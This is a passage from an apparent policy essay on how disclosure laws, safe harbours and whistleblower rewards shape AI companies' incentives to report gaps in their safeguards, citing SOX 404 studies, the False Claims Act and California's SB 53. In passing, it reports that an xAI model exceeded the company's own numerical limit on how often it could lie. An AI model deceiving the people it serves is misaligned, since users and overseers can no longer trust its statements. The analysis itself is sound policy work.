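All these laws punish silence or falsehood, but a company will admit a gap only if doing so leaves it better off than hiding the gap. The closest evidence comes from accounting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of US public companies to report every year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. They must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts.

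Some companies restate their accounts, which means correcting figures they have published. If weak controls caused the original error, researchers can check whether managers had reported the weakness at the time. Rice and Weber (2012) did this in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* and found that only a minority of such companies had reported their weaknesses, and that the share fell over time. Companies that needed outside funding were less likely to report a weakness, which fits the cost model, since an admission would cost them more.

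Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined disclosures by 659 companies and found no evidence that penalties were more likely for those that had failed to report a weakness in their internal controls. Companies that had reported one were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to lose managers or auditors. They were also more likely to face SEC sanctions, although the evidence for this was weaker.

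Rice and colleagues suggest that this is because a manager who has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later not to have known about it, while one who reported nothing still can. An honest report therefore helps the other side's lawyers make their case. According to the American Accounting Association, which published the study, the researchers called for stringent enforcement but conceded that it would be difficult because reporting on controls involves so much judgement.

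The result does not prove that honest reporting is a bad policy, because the study covers only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. A company that reported a weakness and repaired it in time would never have needed to restate, so the sample leaves out the companies that gained most from reporting. Those that reported a weakness and still had to restate may already have had worse problems. Some of the companies that reported no weakness probably didn't know they had one, which the law treats more leniently than lying.

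Even so, the findings should worry anyone designing a public record of AI safeguards. If Larkmoor admits that 14 researchers have permanent access to its model weights and a thief then copies the weights through one of those accounts, plaintiffs will cite the admission first in any lawsuit. A competitor with the same gap but a vague entry can claim it didn't know about the gap. Unless the law treats the competitor more harshly, Larkmoor's lawyers will advise it to be vague as well.

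### Whether penalties reward vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. When xAI set a numerical limit on how often its model could lie and then released one that exceeded it, outsiders could see the conflict at once. Nobody could easily show that Amazon had failed to apply "appropriate safeguards". The SolarWinds ruling similarly allowed claims over specific statements on the company's website to proceed, but not claims over its general praise for its own security. In the cost model, vague wording lowers *p* without fixing anything, and it costs much less than a safeguard.

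This may be happening. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is much thinner than its voluntary policy. One company's documents can't show that the law caused the difference, but a cautious lawyer would recommend that arrangement. The objection is strong, and SB 53 addresses only part of it. A company can't avoid the law by publishing nothing, and it can't lie about what it has implemented, but it can still publish a framework that is almost impossible to break.

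Legislators could respond by setting minimum content requirements. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each of ten subjects but doesn't require the approach to be good. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets developers design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. According to the report, California still has to choose how detailed the frameworks should be.

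In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state go further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. Moses (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026) adds that the federal government, whose Justice Department has a task force targeting state AI laws, would oppose any binding standard.

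A baseline stops a company from promising nothing, but precise rules can go out of date. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is precise, but within seven months of taking effect it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A state could reduce this problem by leaving some of the safeguards to the company but requiring it to fill in the fields of the status record, such as an exact claim, a scope and a date. Somebody could then check whatever the company chose to promise.

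A safe harbour encourages honesty by reducing or removing the penalty for a company that meets certain conditions, such as promptly reporting its own violation. The False Claims Act has a limited one. If a company tells the government everything it knows about a violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any case has begun, a court can reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to no less than twice.

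That is a small reward for a company with a good chance of never being found out. Suppose the government has lost $2 million. Disclosure would cost at least $4 million, while exposure would cost $6 million, so disclosure pays only if

p > 4/6, or about 67%

This ignores the per-claim penalties and assumes the court awards the full amounts, though settlements are often lower. A safe harbour for AI safeguards would need a larger discount to change many decisions. If disclosure cost $500,000 and exposure still cost $6 million, a company would come forward whenever it put its chance of exposure above about 8%.

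A generous safe harbour could also let companies leave gaps open, so it should expire unless the company fixes the gap by an agreed date. But this condition can again make hiding a gap cheaper than disclosing it. If the fix costs $5 million, a company that comes forward pays $5.5 million for the disclosure and repair together. With a 10% chance of exposure and an *F* of $6 million, hiding the gap has an expected cost of only $600,000. A safe harbour with a repair deadline therefore works best for gaps that are cheap to fix or likely to be exposed anyway.

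Other safe harbours reward companies for having safeguards rather than for admitting that they lack them. Ohio gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as ISO 27001. California's SB 813, which created a class of state-approved auditors for AI, is more cautious. By Moses's account, the audits are voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability in a later lawsuit. This seems wise, because a certificate can reveal little about controls outside its scope. If passing an audit were a complete defence, companies would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

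Rewards for whistleblowers raise *p* directly, which makes every other penalty more effective. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Giving them a share of the money recovered, as the False Claims Act does, would achieve little unless the present $1 million cap on fines were much higher. A 30% share of $1 million is $300,000, and an engineer who had to leave a leading AI company could easily lose more than that in salary and equity. The SEC's reward programme pays out only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so the largest penalty for a single SB 53 violation would not qualify under the same rule.

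Rewards for whistleblowers also have drawbacks. Employees might go straight to the authorities without giving the company a chance to fix the problem, or wait for a small gap to become a valuable case. Requiring them to report internally first would reduce unnecessary cases, but it would also warn a dishonest company and give it a chance to clean up its records. The False Claims Act does not require internal reporting, though MORSECORP's head of security says he went to the company's executives first.
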